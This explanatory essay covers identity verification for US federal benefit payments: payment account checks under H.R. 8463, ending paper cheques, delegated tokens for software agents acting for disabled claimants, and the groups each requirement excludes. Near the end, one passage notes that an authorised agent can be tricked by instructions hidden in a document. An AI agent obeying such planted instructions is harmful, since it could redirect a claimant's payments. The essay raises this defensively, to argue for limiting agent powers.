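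H.R. 8463, which the House passed on 8 June 2026, would make such checks compulsory. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) requires the account to belong to the payee "or a valid designee", which could protect people who use a relative's account. Officials could not take action against someone solely because of a data match. They would also have to verify eligibility independently, though only "when necessary or appropriate" or when another law required it. The Treasury would have to report every quarter how often it found and corrected wrong data, which would help fill the gap in its current figures.

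LegiScan's *Comments* page lists the bill's arrival in the Senate on 9 June as its last action. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had urged a House committee to reject it and two related bills as grave threats to privacy. The version the House later passed generally limits agencies to asking whether records match, and sets prison terms of up to five years for unlawful disclosure. These provisions address part of the objection, but the bill would still let the Treasury query far more personal data than before.

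The Federal Register (2026) describes an order to end paper cheques for federal payments, with limited exceptions. The Treasury has a reason for this, since its cheques are 16 times as likely as electronic payments to be reported lost, stolen, undeliverable or altered. But without cheques, people who can't open a bank account may not get paid unless the agency offers a prepaid card or grants an exception.

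### When the claimant needs software

A software agent acting with the claimant's permission could make benefits much easier to claim. It could read letters aloud to a blind man and fill in the form as he dictated, or help a woman who can't read to answer a text menu. A rule that blocks all software would block these claimants along with the criminals.

The NIST guidelines do not clearly provfor such an agent. They define the person proving an identity as a human being. A "process assistant" may translate or help with accessibility, but the definition covers only individuals. Someone who vouches for an applicant may not act on the applicant's behalf.

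One solution is for the claimant to prove his identity by logging in, then choose what the software agent may do. The agency would issue a signed token that could, for example, let the agent read letters and upload documents for three months, but not change the bank account. The agent would present the token with each request, and the agency would record that software had acted for him. This would be safer than sharing his password with a helper, as some blind people now do, because a shared password gives the helper full control and leaves no sign that someone else used it.

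Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) find in *AI Identity* that OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for such permissions, works well when a person delegates directly to one agent but does not cover longer chains of delegation. If the blind man's agent used a translation agent, which then used a third service to read a scanned letter, each should have fewer powers than the one before. No standard in use lets the benefit agency check the whole chain.

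Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated AI agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys. A benefit office that received a request with a shared key could not tell whose agent had sent it. The United States has no federal law on AI identity, and by April 2026 NIST had produced a concept paper on the subject but no practical instructions.

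Lin and colleagues propose that each software agent store its owner's biometric data and run only when the owner matches it. A public blockchain register would link the agent to a verified person, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that it was running the registered program. A thief who stole only the key could not operate the agent. But an old labourer with worn fingerprints might be unable to start his own agent.

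Three problems remain in all these designs:

- **Lost keys.** If the only key is in a lost phone, the claimant can neither use the agent nor authorise a new one. NIST encourages people to register at least two ways of logging in, but the poorest are the least likely to own a second device. If a helpline can restore access, an impersonating agent will call it.
- **Coercion.** A signature proves that someone used the key, but the owner may have acted under threat. A short delay before any change of bank account, with a call to the old phone number, would give some victims a chance to object. It would not help if the abuser answered the phone.
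- **Revocation.** Cancelling a permission works only when the agency checks an up-to-date list. An office that downloads the list weekly could accept a stolen token for up to seven days. Cancelling too easily is also dangerous, because an impostor could cut off a genuine claimant's agent with one call.

An agent with a valid token may still misbehave, because someone can trick it with instructions hidden in a document. As Otsuka and colleagues note, a credential can identify an agent but can't guarantee what it will do next. Restricting what agents can do therefore makes more sense than banning them. An agent that can only upload a payslip can do little harm. A request to redirect a pension should get a separate check, whether a person or a machine makes it.

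### Which groups each requirement excludes

The defences place different demands on a claimant:

| Defence | Smartphone | Document or official record | Travel | Working biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credential on a phone | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, to enrol | Not if a PIN can unlock it |
| Proof of personhood | Usually | Depends on the issuer | Often, to enrol | Usually, to prevent double enrolment |
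| In-person proofing, NIST level 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code sent by post | No | Yes, and a confirmed address | No | No |
| Payment account check | No | An account in a matching name | No | No |
| Authorised agent with a token | Usually, or a computer | Yes, to prove the owner's identity | No | Only in some designs |

Each requirement removes different people, and the alternatives have costs of their own:

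| Requirement | Who is most likely to be excluded | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | Poor people, rural women, families who share a phone | Plastic card, office visit or letter |
| Document or official record | Homeless and displaced people, those whom no office has registered | Trusted referee, or someone who can vouch |
| Travel | Disabled people, carers, remote villagers, daily-wage workers | Home visit or video call |
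| Working biometrics | Old people and manual workers for fingerprints, blind people for face checks | Comparison by trained staff, or a posted code |
| Account in the claimant's name | People without a bank account, or who depend on a relative's | Approved designee or prepaid card |

An agency can exclude fewer people by offering several ways to prove identity, but thieves will look for the weakest one. NIST therefore requires companies to give each option comparable protection overall. The options don't have to use the same technology, but each should make mass fraud difficult.

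Suppose that 250,000 of a programme's 1 million claimants can't use a phone credential. A posted code works for 200,000 of them, and the other 50,000 need a home visit. At $2 a letter and $40 a visit, the two alternatives together cost $2.4 million, or $2.40 for each claimant in the programme. Agents can request thousands of letters and visits in other people's names, but criminals still need someone to collect each letter or meet each visitor.
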